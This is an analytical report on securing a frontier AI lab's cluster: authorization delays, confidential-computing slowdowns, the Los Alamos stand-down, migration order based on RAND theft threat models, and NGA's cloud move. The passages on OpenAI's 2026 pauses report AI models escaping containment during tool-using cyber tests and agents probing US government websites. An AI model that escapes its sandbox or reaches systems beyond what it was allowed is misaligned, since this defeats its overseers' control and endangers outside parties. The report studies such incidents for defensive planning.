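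The evidence for this remedy is indirect. People blame unclear expectations for long delays, but nobody has measured whether publishing those expectations shortens the delays. Intelligence agencies offer a partial comparison. Carroll thinks their approvals can be faster because a program deals with one authorizing organization and one process. But these agencies also have mandatory shared services and stable funding, and Carroll gives no approval times, so the single process may explain only part of any difference in speed.

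Prioritizing controls also carries a risk familiar to officials, that the program will stop working on security once it has its approval. For this reason, the official in Carroll's example wants every control in place at the start. The example cluster's official could list a few critical controls, such as two-person approval for copying weights and sandboxes with no route to the weight storage, and put the rest in the remediation plan. The authorization would then end automatically if the engineers missed a date in the plan.

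Machine-readable evidence saves work each time someone checks or reuses an authorization package. NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a common format that lets software read, validate and transfer the package's documents. For example, a nightly test could record in the security plan which machines can reach the weight storage, so an engineer wouldn't have to take screenshots before every review.

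Automation is hardest at the beginning. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* warns that companies would have to involve their engineers heavily, and describes submissions that ranged from extremely high quality to "terribly confusing". Automation therefore saves time overall only if it is used repeatedly. If a lab spent 400 hours building it and saved ten hours on each weekly model version, it would recover the time in 40 weeks. The effort would not be worthwhile for a cluster that expected one review every three years.

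Reciprocity has the strongest record of use, at least for unclassified clouds. According to GAO, the 24 largest agencies' uses of FedRAMP authorizations rose from 926 in July 2019 to 1,478 in April 2023. There were then 300 authorized services, so agencies used each almost five times on average. In fiscal 2025 FedRAMP counted 350 new cases of reuse, compared with 131 new authorizations on the traditional route. Agencies do accept one another's assessments, then, but these figures don't measure how many weeks each reuse saved.

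Military reciprocity works much less well. The second official may not know that an assessment exists, because officials restrict access to their packages and must approve each request by hand. Once the package arrives, its format and controls may not match what the second official wants. The second official also gains little by accepting it. Carroll reports that programs frequently give up, start a new package and upload the old documents again, which makes reciprocity "replication with extra steps". Even in the more flexible 20x pilot, FedRAMP found no participant interested in reusing an existing assessment such as SOC 2, a common commercial security audit. The example cluster's official should agree on formats and methods with the outside auditor before the first assessment, so that one package can serve both.

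Carroll's figure of more than 80 percent for inherited controls applies only to applications designed for a shared platform, such as the Air Force's Platform One or the Navy's Black Pearl. Custom hardware inherits a smaller share of its controls, and an AI cluster is mostly custom hardware.

Inheriting 80 percent of controls could also save much less than 80 percent of the assessment time. The remaining controls are likely to be the difficult ones, because a platform can supply login and logging but can't show that a model's code stays in its sandbox. In the 370-control high baseline, 80 percent is 296 controls. If each of those took an hour to assess and each of the other 74 took an eight-hour day, the whole assessment would take 888 hours, and inheritance would save only a third of it. That saving would still be worthwhile, and the lab would get it again with every new cluster on the same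 platform.

Inheritance can also hold security back. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that lengthy approvals delay more secure designs in the company's government, Secret and Top Secret clouds. A lab that moved its tests into a classified cloud might gain guards and cleared staff but also get an older network design than Amazon's commercial cloud uses.

Congress set mandatory deadlines for authorizing officials in Section 1521 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. Carroll describes the deadlines as department-wide and says that officials must justify delays in writing and that stalled cases go to a higher level. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the deadlines more narrowly, as covering cloud-hosted platforms, services and applications. Under that reading, a program with its own hardware outside the cloud has no deadline. Nobody has yet published evidence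 that the law speeds up approvals. The deadlines also can't shorten the months before a package reaches the official, when Carroll thinks most of the delay occurs.

### Penalties in place of prior approval

The Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, proposed a more radical solution in January 2025. As Carroll describes it, vendors would skip compliance before authorization, compete on performance and innovation, and face financial liability if something went wrong. More companies could then afford to sell to the military, and new software would reach users sooner.

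Delay can do serious harm too, so refusing or postponing an approval isn't automatically the safe choice. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who firmly believed that civilians had died because of faulty software while critical fixes were waiting for authorization. This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish that the fixes would have saved them.

Carroll replies that a penalty can't repair some kinds of damage. If a system that nobody assessed leaks military secrets or causes deaths, the vendor's payment won't recover the secrets or bring back the dead. Carroll concedes that the board's approach may have merit in lower-risk commercial settings.

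The two positions differ mainly over the first approval, and that disagreement depends on how much of the possible damage somebody could reverse or pay for. Carroll would require an assessment before the first authorization, but would then let the rest of the military use the same system automatically if it met the published critical controls. After deployment, AI would continuously run attack tests to find problems, and a "no list" would exclude systems such as nuclear command and control. For software that its makers can easily update, Carroll accepts that fixing flaws later can be less risky than holding back an important capability.

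Carroll has the better argument for model weights, because a lab can't retrieve a stolen copy and the public may bear most of the loss. Liability also doesn't work inside a company, because the lab would be fining itself. The board's approach suits changes that are easy to undo, such as adding a tool that displays test results and has no access to the weights. Engineers could install the tool immediately and have it reviewed within a month.

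The board's concern about delay does apply if researchers keep running dangerous tests on an older, weaker network while they wait. Suppose the chance of a theft is 4 percent per year on the old network, 2 percent on the new cluster before its full review, and 1 percent afterward, and the review takes six months. Staying on the old network until the review ends gives a risk of about 2.5 percent over the first year. Moving at once and reviewing the cluster while it is in use gives about 1.5 percent. Pausing the tests until the review ends gives 0.5 percent, but the lab would get no test results for six months.

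Moving early weakens the official's position, because it is harder to shut down a cluster that 60 people use than to keep it closed. The official could reduce this problem by requiring the critical controls and the attack test first, then signing an authorization that expires after six months unless the full review is finished. If it expires, the tests should stop rather than move back to the old network, which is less secure.

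## Effects on research speed: measurements and documented stoppages

Approval delays a cluster once, but the controls can slow researchers for as long as the cluster runs. Encryption can slow computation, reviews can delay changes, and isolation can cut researchers off from tools and data. After a security failure, work may stop completely. Benchmarks suggest that the loss of computing speed can be small if engineers configure the software well. Waiting for reviews could slow research much more, although the evidence is weaker. Stoppages are well documented, but government auditors couldn't determine the cost of one famous stoppage.

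### Slower computation

Confidential computing is a security control that isolates weights and data from a server's administrators. Engineers can measure its effect on speed by running the same job on the same machine with the protection on and off. Asad and Grunseid (2026) made this comparison in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, using a server with eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators. Protection reduced the throughput (work finished per second) of a model with 229 billion parameters by about 1.5 percent on four accelerators and 3 percent on all eight. It reduced training throughput on eight accelerators by 10 to 13 percent.

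The accelerators do arithmetic as fast with the protection as without it, and the extra time goes into communication. A server's main processor hands work to an accelerator in small pieces. Each handover took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In an artificial test with about 181 handovers per step, the protection increased the step time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the whole step in advance and handed it over as one package, the time rose only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds. Training slows down more because the accelerators constantly exchange results over encrypted links, and packaging the work doesn't remove that traffic.

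*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports a much larger loss on the newer B300. Language models lost 13 to 27 percent of their throughput, although basic arithmetic ran at 99.8 percent of normal speed. With protection on, transfers between the processor and an accelerator often have to queue, so software that tries to run them in parallel wastes time. Changing one setting recovered 57 percent of the loss in one test, and a small patch recovered up to 92 percent under heavy load.

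Loading a model can be slow too. The default software took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, and Yin and Wang's replacement took 8.4 seconds. A researcher who restarted that model ten times a day would wait about 48 minutes with the default software and less than two with the replacement.

The two sets of results are fairly compatible, because Asad and Grunseid also measured losses of 30 to 40 percent with badly configured software. A lab can probably get close to their 1 to 3 percent after tuning, but it should expect a much larger loss if it only switches the protection on. Both pairs work for companies in the confidential computing business and have an interest in showing that the slowdowns can be fixed. Yin and Wang's main figures come from single runs, which are enough to show large effects but not small differences. Even a careful team can get a misleading number.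 One of Asad and Grunseid's early runs showed a 16 percent loss for a job that really loses 2 percent, because an earlier test had left the accelerator in a bad state.

The low figures apply best to models that write long answers, such as agents working through a hacking task. They apply less well to a multiple-choice biology test, which has long questions and one-letter answers. Researchers who keep changing the model's internal computations may be unable to record each step in advance, so they would probably lose more than the tuned figures suggest.

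In the example cluster, eight B200 accelerators have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total, too little for the model's two terabytes of weights. The lab would have to spread the model over at least two servers, and neither pair measured protected traffic between servers. Eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes, which would hold the weights but leave little memory for running the model. The lab should test its own model on a few servers before it assumes a 3 percent loss.

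At the assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour, running all 512 accelerators for a year costs about $13.5 million. A 3 percent loss would waste about $400,000 of that, a 13 percent loss $1.7 million and a 27 percent loss $3.6 million. Monitoring at the rate OpenAI reported would take up about 85 accelerators, and well-tuned encryption about 15. The lab should add the two together when deciding how many accelerators to buy.

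Accountants would notice small losses in throughput more than researchers would. A two-hour run would take about four minutes longer with a 3 percent loss and 44 minutes longer with a 27 percent loss. A researcher who starts the run before lunch may not mind either delay, but one who needs six runs in a day would mind the longer one.

### Waiting for approval and losing access

The evidence on waiting comes mainly from people describing their experience. Guo (2024), in *NIST High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*, lists complaints from the group's minutes. Members said that approved software lists and a ban on user-installed software don't suit supercomputers. They also said that people interpret the framework's controls very differently, which would make it hard for a researcher to predict how long a request will take.

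This is useful testimony because the group's collaborators include several national laboratories. But Guo's slides contain no measured delays, and people who run and secure supercomputers may not notice the experiments that researchers give up on. Guo advises operators to measure how much each security tool slows the machine, and Guo and colleagues describe their 2026 overlay as "performance-conscious". A lab could also measure how much security slows people by recording when someone requests a change and when they can use it.

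Security controls can also disable ordinary engineering tools. NVIDIA's confidential mode turns off detailed profiling because the profiler could leak protected data. Engineers use profiling to find out why a program is slow, so in the example cluster they would have to reproduce the problem on an unprotected server with dummy weights. That should work for inefficient code, but it won't help if the slowdown depends on what the real model does.

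OpenAI gave up a more important tool in October, when it barred internet access during the training of its frontier models, as reported in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. A model learning to search the web then has to practice on a substitute, such as saved pages. Saved pages make experiments easier to repeat, but the model can only reach sites that someone saved in advance. The effect depends heavily on the research, and a team that tests mathematical ability would hardly notice it.

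### What review delays would cost the example cluster

A rough calculation, in which every input is an assumption, shows why waiting for reviews may matter more than slow computation. Each of 60 researchers works 40 hours a week, and each change to code or settings takes 20 hours of work before review. With instant reviews, the researchers would complete 120 reviewed changes a week, or two each. The calculation compares reviews that take one hour with reviews that take two working days, or 16 hours.

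If researchers can do nothing else while they wait, each change takes 21 hours in the first case and 36 in the second. The weekly total falls from 120 changes to 114 in the first case and 67 in the second. The two-day delay reduces output by 44 percent, about as much as losing 27 of the 60 researchers. This is less than the 80 percent loss implied by multiplying 120 changes by 16 hours, because researchers who spend time waiting make fewer than 120 changes.

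Most researchers have other work they can do during a review, such as scoring transcripts or planning the next experiment. The loss then depends on how much of the wait they can use:

| Assumed review delay | No other work possible | Half the wait is useful | All of it is useful, except two hours spent switching tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 5% of working time lost | 2% | 5%, because switching isn't worthwhile |
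| Two working days | 44% | 22% | 6% |

If researchers work on other projects while they wait, a lab's total output can be almost the same with two-day reviews as with one-hour reviews, but each project still takes longer. Suppose a project needs ten changes, each of which depends on the result of the one before. It would take 200 working hours (five weeks) with instant reviews, 210 with one-hour reviews and 360 (nine weeks) with two-day reviews. If the lab needs the result to decide whether to release a model next month, progress on other projects won't help.

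A lab also shouldn't try to save money on reviewers. If each review takes 30 minutes of a person's time, 120 reviews a week take 60 hours. One reviewer would fall further behind every week, but two would have some time to spare. The second salary would cost much less than leaving researchers idle. The SL5 draft's ban on interactive coding in enclaves makes quick reviews even more important.

### The Los Alamos stand-down

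On July 16, 2004, the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs and maintains nuclear weapons, suspended nearly all its work. A laser accident had partially blinded a student, two classified computer disks seemed to be missing, and lab officials said employees had tried to cover up both incidents. SecurityInfoWatch's *Government Denies $14M Costs for Los Alamos Security Shutdown* (2005) reports that the disks had never existed. Lab staff nonetheless identified more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, of which 430 needed attention before work could resume.

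Managers sorted 384 activities by risk and brought the work back in stages, according to GAO's *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). Almost all of the 341 low-risk activities, including office work and unclassified computing, resumed by mid-August. Most of the 25 moderate-risk activities followed between the end of August and November. The 18 most hazardous, which included work with nuclear materials or classified disks, mostly resumed between October and February. Some essential work continued throughout under special oversight, and a few of these activities didn't return to normal until May 2005.

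The lab estimated the cost of the stoppage at $121 million, while the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the lab, put the upper limit at $370 million. Most of the gap comes from how they counted people who had partly returned to work. For example, a department might cost $10,000 a day and spend 10 percent of its time on high-risk work. Once all its other work had resumed, the lab would count $1,000 a day as lost, while the agency would still count the full $10,000. The agency also included far more of the cost of support staff.

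GAO concluded that neither number was accurate, because the lab hadn't recorded how employees spent their time. The lab's figure was too low because it left out support for work that was still suspended. Including that support would have raised it to about $155 million. The agency's figure was too high because many people had gone back to low-risk work. Some scientists whose experiments were stopped also used the time to write papers or clear a backlog.

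The lab spent about $2 billion a year, so the two estimates equal roughly three and ten weeks of its spending. Neither includes the cost of fixing the 3,047 problems the lab put off until after the restart, or the later cost of delayed programs.

The delays were serious but mostly temporary. The final design review for one refurbished warhead was three months late. By September 2005, almost all programs had recovered, according to their managers, and the weapons program had changed only one major delivery date. But the programs had protected their dates by dropping less important tests and giving scientists less time to analyze data, so some research was lost even when projects finished on schedule.

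Some of the worst delays happened at other sites. Staff at Pantex, a Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, couldn't get information stored on Los Alamos's classified disks, which was the main reason two of their hazard analyses ran about three and six months late. An AI lab could similarly delay an outside auditor or another of its own teams if all its test results were on a suspended cluster. It should keep an approved copy of the results where a shutdown won't affect it.

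It should also set up a way to record lost time before anything goes wrong. When the agency asked Los Alamos to correct its time records from October 2004, the lab said this would take over 16,000 hours and cost about $1.6 million. For the example cluster, one label in the job scheduler and another in the researchers' timesheets would be enough to distinguish suspended work from ordinary waiting.

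The stand-down didn't permanently fix security. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) reports that a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information in 2006. There might have been more breaches without the stand-down, but nobody can tell from one lab's record.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's pauses were shorter and covered less of its work. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that let them run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately. On August 18, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

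The two-week figure can overstate or understate the delay. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so the whole company didn't lose two weeks. But the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI made the announcement, as were many jobs involving its Astra model. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount.

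TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links a second pause to the DNS incident of September 20. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, from that day until October 1. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision on September 25, a few hours after the company disclosed other incidents involving government websites, which would make the pause six days. Some work may have stopped before the public announcement, but the company's own dates are probably the better guide to lost research time.

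Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL. OpenAI had already told reporters in September that it expected to pause again as AI develops. Labs should therefore allow for more than one stoppage in their research schedules.

An 11-day stop would waste about $400,000 of computing time on the example cluster, nearly the same as a 3 percent slowdown over a year. Restarting in stages, as Los Alamos did, would reduce the loss. If half the cluster's work could safely resume after two days and the rest after 11, the average loss would be 6.5 days. The authorization package could list in advance which work may resume first, so that managers wouldn't have to decide during an emergency.

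These stoppages are also time lost to weak security, so a fair comparison between a secured cluster and an open one has to include them. Suppose a weakly protected cluster loses 25 days a year, about the combined length of OpenAI's two pauses, and better controls would prevent half of that. The controls would save 12.5 days, or 3.4 percent of the year. If well-tuned encryption were enough to prevent those stoppages, the time saved could make up for the slowdown it causes. Controls that slowed research by 20 percent would still need another justification, such as a lower risk of theft. One company's experience over one summer is a poor basis for predicting how often stoppages happen, so a lab should repeat the calculation with several rates.

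### How a lab could measure the effect

A lab that moves everyone into the secured cluster on the same day won't be able to tell how the move affected research speed, because a new model might arrive that month or a deadline might make everybody work harder. A lab with 60 researchers could instead split them into six teams of ten, record their output for 12 weeks, and then move one team every few weeks, in random order. The lab could then compare the teams that had moved with those still waiting. Until they move, teams should work only on models that the lab considers safe enough for the old network.

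The lab would also need a way to measure output. Counting experiments encourages people to split one experiment into three. It would be better to count useful results, as judged by researchers who don't know which network produced them, and to measure the time from an idea to its first result. Teams should also record the experiments they abandon because of the controls, since a log of delays wouldn't include them. People are slow with any new system, so the lab should analyze the first month after each move separately.

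Six teams are enough to detect only fairly large effects. If a team's weekly output typically varies by 30 percent around its average, and the lab has 12 weeks of data for each team before the move and 12 after it, the smallest loss the lab could reliably detect is about 14 percent at best. It would usually miss a loss of 3 percent. The lab should therefore measure the effect on computation separately, with benchmarks on a few servers, and use the staged move to measure how the controls affect people's work as a whole.

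The lab needs a different experiment for reviews because researchers submit so many changes. It could randomly send low-risk changes either to an automated check that takes an hour or to the usual two-day review. At 120 changes a week, it would have 1,200 cases after ten weeks. It could compare how soon researchers got their results and how many mistakes each kind of review missed.

An outside researcher could start studying how authorization affects research speed by using existing supercomputers. According to Guo, machines that belong to the US government must go through authorization, whereas those funded by the National Science Foundation have no formal compliance requirement. Some scientists may have accounts on both kinds of machine. A study could ask them to run the same unclassified program on each and record the time from requesting an account to getting the first correct result.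 Comparing the machines' total output would be misleading, since many government machines are used for weapons research and the foundation's machines are used for open science.

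## Which workloads to move first: threat models and expert judgement

A lab would learn the most about the burden of the controls by moving teams into a secured cluster in random order, but this only suits work that is safe enough to wait. The lab has to choose the order for everything else. No published study compares migration orders, so the case for any order rests on threat models, security experts' judgment, and analogy with other migrations. These are fairly good grounds for deciding what to move first but weak grounds for ordering the rest.

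### What RAND's experts would secure first

RAND's 2024 study of weight security lists 38 ways to steal a model, in nine categories. They range from exploiting unpatched software to bribing an employee or breaking in with weapons. Attackers have used most of them on real systems. Experts rated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight methods were probably out of reach for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for leading states. A lab that can't yet stop criminals can postpone defenses against those eight.

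The theft method that matters most in deciding which workloads to move first is stealing an additional, less secure copy of a model, because a thief needs only one. Suppose a model exists in five places, each with an independent 2 percent chance of theft per year. The chance that somebody steals at least one copy is 9.6 percent. If the lab moves four of the copies into a single store with a 0.2 percent chance of theft, the total falls to 2.2 percent, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the copy that wasn't moved.

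RAND's priorities follow the same logic. At SL2, the lab first gathers all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, a step RAND describes as a prerequisite for many other controls. At SL3, it reduces the number of people with access, makes it hard to copy the weights through the remaining access routes, and adds a second independent layer of defense. SL4 calls for four such layers and SL5 for eight.

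The 32 people RAND interviewed were well placed to judge, since 14 of them were senior staff at frontier AI companies and six worked on information security in government. But most commented on only a minority of the 38 methods, and the researchers combined their views by judgment instead of averaging them. The experts also agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which ones contribute most to security. A lab needs to know the latter to choose an order, so the experts' advice is weakest for that decision.

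Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. The example cluster can mostly avoid this dispute by giving researchers who run tests only the model's answers. Then only the six administrators and the few researchers who modify the model or study its internals have direct access to the weights.

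### Why weights can move and ideas can't

A lab also has research ideas to protect, such as a cheaper way to train a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's method to these ideas. It lists 44 ways to steal an idea, in the same nine categories, and 38 of them come from the earlier study. The six new ones include reading over someone's shoulder, drawing a researcher out in conversation, and learning from former employees.

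Most people who use a model never need to read its weights, so a lab can keep the weights in one place and let everyone else send questions. A small idea is harder to confine because it exists in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it, who need it to do their jobs. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even some of the most important ideas could leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend.

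Their five protection levels, which match the same five classes of attacker, rely mainly on dividing up knowledge. At the second level, teams share sensitive work only with people who need it. The third adds formal compartments with lists of authorized members, and the fourth separates the compartments with encryption. At the fifth, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments, all work on protected ideas happens at approved sites, and some staff may have to live there. A researcher who knew the lab's best training method might then be barred from learning how the lab designs its models, even if their job was to combine the two.

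This difference affects the order in two ways. A lab can finish moving its weights, and it gets most of the benefit when it deletes the last copy on the old network. Moving idea-heavy work into the same cluster protects the code but not the conversations, so the benefit is smaller unless the lab also restricts its people. The easier restrictions don't need a cluster, so a lab can start need-to-know sharing and proper exit procedures this month, while engineers are still installing the servers.

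There is a good argument for protecting ideas before weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen idea can improve every model the thief trains afterward, while stolen weights give the thief only one model. They also report that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching today's model two years from now would take an eighth of the computing power it takes today, so stolen weights lose their commercial value fairly quickly.

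But a thief can use stolen weights the same day, whereas a stolen idea is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. If the model helps people make weapons, the theft may do serious harm within the first few months. The lab should move the weights first and start the cheap protections for ideas at the same time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an organization might reasonably aim for the fourth level for its weights and the second for its ideas.

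This study rests on less evidence than the earlier one. Twenty experts took part, ten of them in person, and only one had expertise in AI research. The study also deliberately sets no priorities among the measures within a level, because organizations start from different positions. A lab can use it to learn what protecting an idea would involve, but not to decide when to do it.

### Scoring eight kinds of work

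A lab can make its own priorities explicit by scoring each kind of work on five criteria. High scores always favor an early move.

- Harm: how much damage would follow if someone stole or misused the models, data or results involved.
- Direct weight access: work that reads or changes protected weights scores 5, work that only needs the model's answers scores 3, and work with no protected weights scores 1.
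- Outside data: work that needs little new material scores high, because somebody has to screen everything that comes in.
- Code change: work with stable programs scores high, because a weight enclave runs only tested and signed code.
- Ease of moving: work that needs little hardware, new equipment or retraining scores high.

The scores below are illustrative guesses about a hypothetical lab, not measurements.

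| Workload | Harm | Weight access | Outside data | Code change | Ease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight storage and keys | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 23 |
| Question-and-answer tests with safeguards reduced | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous data | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| Interpretability (studying the model's internals) | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Cyber tests with tools | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
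| Large training runs | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 15 |
| Automated research agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Small experiments on public models | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

Fine-tuning on hazardous data scores high on harm because each run can produce weights more dangerous than the originals. Large training runs score lowest on ease because they need a steady supply of new data and far more than 512 accelerators. Research agents constantly write new programs, so signing each one would be impractical.

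With equal weights, the lab would move the workloads in the order the table lists them. Equal weighting favors convenience, though, because three of the five criteria measure how little trouble a move would cause. The next table shows how each workload's rank changes if the lab counts one criterion five times.

| Workload | Equal weights | Harm ×5 | Weight access ×5 | Ease ×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
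| Weight storage and keys | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Question-and-answer tests | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Hazardous-data fine-tuning | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Cyber tests with tools | 5 (tie) | 4 (tie) | 6 | 6 |
| Large training runs | 5 (tie) | 4 (tie) | 4 | 8 |
| Automated research agents | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Small experiments | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

Weight storage ranks first or second under every weighting, and hazardous-data fine-tuning is always in the top three. Most of the other ranks depend on the lab's priorities. A lab that mainly fears theft would move interpretability before ordinary tests, while one that mainly wants a smooth start would do the reverse. Changing a single score can also change the ranks. Research agents are seventh in every column, but raising their harm score from 4 to 5 would put them above interpretability when harm counts five times.

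Adding up scores also doesn't show that several of these workloads use the same model. When the lab moves the weights and deletes the old copies, fine-tuning and interpretability lose access to the model they work on, so they have to move at the same time, pause, or temporarily switch to a public model. Leaving a copy behind for them would undo much of the benefit of the move.

A workload can rank low and still be unsafe to run where it is. Cyber tests with tools rank only fourth to sixth because they are hard to move, but OpenAI's models escaped during tests like these in July. The lab should stop such tests or run them without tools until the new sandboxes are ready.

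### Three rival orders

Some security staff would move **the most dangerous work first**, regardless of convenience, because the damage from stolen weights is permanent and each month on the old network gives thieves another chance to take them. This puts everything valuable in one place, which is the usual objection, but it hardly matters for secrecy because the copies are nearly identical and a thief who takes one does about as much damage as if they took five. It does raise the chance that a single fire or failure destroys the working copies, but the example cluster can tolerate an outage, and an encrypted backup would guard against permanent loss.

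A better objection to moving the most dangerous model first is that new systems contain mistakes and new operators make more of them. If that model moves first, it will already be on the disks when the lab discovers that the storage permissions are badly configured.

That is the argument for moving the easiest work first, as a pilot. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes small government-backed facilities that run finished models but don't train new ones. People could use them to test security technology, train staff and solve design problems before anyone spends tens of billions of dollars on a full-scale site. The facilities could also house models in an emergency, if they turn out to be dangerous only after training. Nevo co-wrote both RAND studies, so the proposal isn't independent of them, but the reasoning is sound and applies to a single company too.

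A pilot's value depends on whether it tests the controls that matter. At the theft rates assumed earlier (4 percent a year on the old network and 2 percent on a newly opened cluster), a three-month pilot that keeps the weights on the old network adds half a percentage point of risk. If the lessons from the pilot cut the new cluster's risk to 1 percent a year, the reduction offsets that added risk within six months of the move. If they cut it only to 1.9 percent, offsetting the added risk takes five years, by which time the model will be obsolete.

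A pilot with small experiments on public models could easily be the second kind. Copying a model that anyone can download wouldn't need two people's approval, so the lab would learn nothing about whether administrators follow the two-person rule. It would learn much more from a pilot with dummy weights that staff have to treat as real.

The third option is to start with whatever takes longest. Thiergart and colleagues chose the controls in their draft this way, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs that may need strong protection to start early on facilities, staff screening and supply chain checks. A lab that waits until after its first theft to order secure rooms will be without them for the next year or two.

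But this sequence is for purchases and offers little guidance on workloads. A lab that followed it alone could work for two years on a shielded room while a spare copy of the weights sat in a shared folder. RAND generally advises organizations to get one level's controls working well before paying for the next, and to begin the slow measures in parallel if they need several levels within a few years. The lab can follow that advice by ordering items with long lead times the same week it starts deleting spare copies, because different people do the two jobs.

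The proposed sequences conflict less than they seem to, because slow purchases can proceed alongside the other work and a rehearsal with dummy weights can provide most of the benefits of a pilot. The remaining choice is how long the rehearsal should last before the real weights arrive.

### How a mapping agency moved to a classified cloud

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces maps and analyzes satellite imagery for US intelligence and the military, moved to the cloud in stages. In the summer of 2014 it became the first intelligence agency to run a working application in C2S, the cloud Amazon Web Services built for the intelligence agencies. Nextgov's *First Intelligence Agency to Host App in Amazon Cloud* (2014) describes the application, Map of the World, as the backbone of the agency's work.

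NGA therefore started with only part of an important workload. According to NGA, it moved the map's foundations first, partly to test what the cloud could do. A year earlier, its security staff had begun working out how to test and secure a shared desktop system, with common email and messaging for all the intelligence agencies, and they adapted that method for the cloud.

The early reports were enthusiastic. NGA's cloud security manager said that using other organizations' shared services had cut the agency's typical security process from 90 days to two weeks. That figure is NGA's own, and the agency didn't report how many systems it covered or whether the faster reviews missed anything. In Fortune's *Intelligence community loves its new Amazon cloud* (2015), speakers at a conference sponsored by Amazon's cloud business said that a single set of infrastructure was more secure than many older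 data centers.

NGA ran into trouble when it went from moving one application to the cloud to moving all of them. Its deputy director, Sue Gordon, announced in 2015 that the agency was moving to the cloud. Mark Chatelain, later its chief information officer, told a conference in 2023 that officials "very quickly found out" that moving every workload wasn't smart. DefenseScoop's *Intelligence agencies confronting challenges with multi-cloud environments* (2023) dates that realization to 2016. That may be too early, because *The Case for Cloud* (2023), from the geospatial intelligence foundation USGIF, quotes Gordon promising in 2017 to "develop everything in the cloud."

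Mark Andress, another chief information officer at NGA, described the problems as cost and latency, the delay before data arrives. Federal News Network's *NGA eager to take advantage of the IT revolution, evolution* adds that rushing to the cloud too often led to unconstrained use and unexpectedly high bills. NGA's staff also had to learn a new job. Nextgov's *What Do US Intelligence Agencies and Netflix Have in Common?* (2015) quotes a speaker who compared moving away from running a data center to switching from football to basketball at halftime.

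NGA responded by assessing each workload separately. Its staff now look at what a project does, what data it uses and where its users are, then decide whether it belongs in the cloud, in the agency's own data center, or partly in each. By the time of Andress's interview, more than half of the agency's systems, but far from all, were in the cloud.

The analogy with an AI lab is loose because NGA moved to share data more widely, whereas a lab moves a dangerous model to restrict access to it. The published accounts also don't cover break-ins, so we can't tell from them whether the order of the move affected security. The management lesson transfers better. NGA learned little about the next hundred applications from moving one successfully, and a lab can't conclude from smooth question-and-answer tests in the new cluster that its training runs will go smoothly too.

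### Identity, logging and keys

Three services have to be in place before any of the eight workloads moves: one to verify who is making each request, one to record what they did, and one to hold the encryption keys. Without them, each workload would need its own temporary versions, which the lab would have to assess and later replace.

Identity comes first because logging and key management depend on it. A log entry can't show who acted if three people share the account, and a key service has to identify who is requesting a key. Central accounts also remove some of the easiest ways for an attacker to get in. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords and former employees. With one identity service, an administrator can disable all of a departing researcher's accounts in a single action.

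Logging has to start before the weights arrive. During the move, people handle the drives that hold the weights, which gives them an unusually good opportunity to make an extra copy. If logging starts the following week, nobody will be able to check whether anyone made one.

The lab also needs new encryption keys. If it re-encrypts the weights during the move but leaves the keys on the old network, an intruder there could still decrypt any copy that leaks. It should create the keys inside the new cluster and destroy the old ones once staff confirm that the moved weights work.

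The intelligence agencies later ran into problems without this groundwork. In 2020 they signed a contract that gave them five cloud providers. Fred Ingham, deputy chief information officer of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, said in 2023 that they had done so without a plan for how the clouds would fit together. He gave the hypothetical example of a job that would collect satellite data in one cloud, process it in a second, analyze it in a third and store the result in a fourth. According to DefenseScoop, the agencies couldn't do this, partly because they lacked common identity management, good ways to move data, and a view across all the clouds.

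NGA, by contrast, began offering its own approved services to others. Agencies could take just an account in its Secret-level cloud, add identity tools that NGA had already accredited, or have NGA run all their security. Most wanted the last option, according to Federal News Network. Research teams would probably choose that option too, since few want to manage accounts and keys. Each team could then inherit the finished controls and focus its own review on what is unusual about its work.

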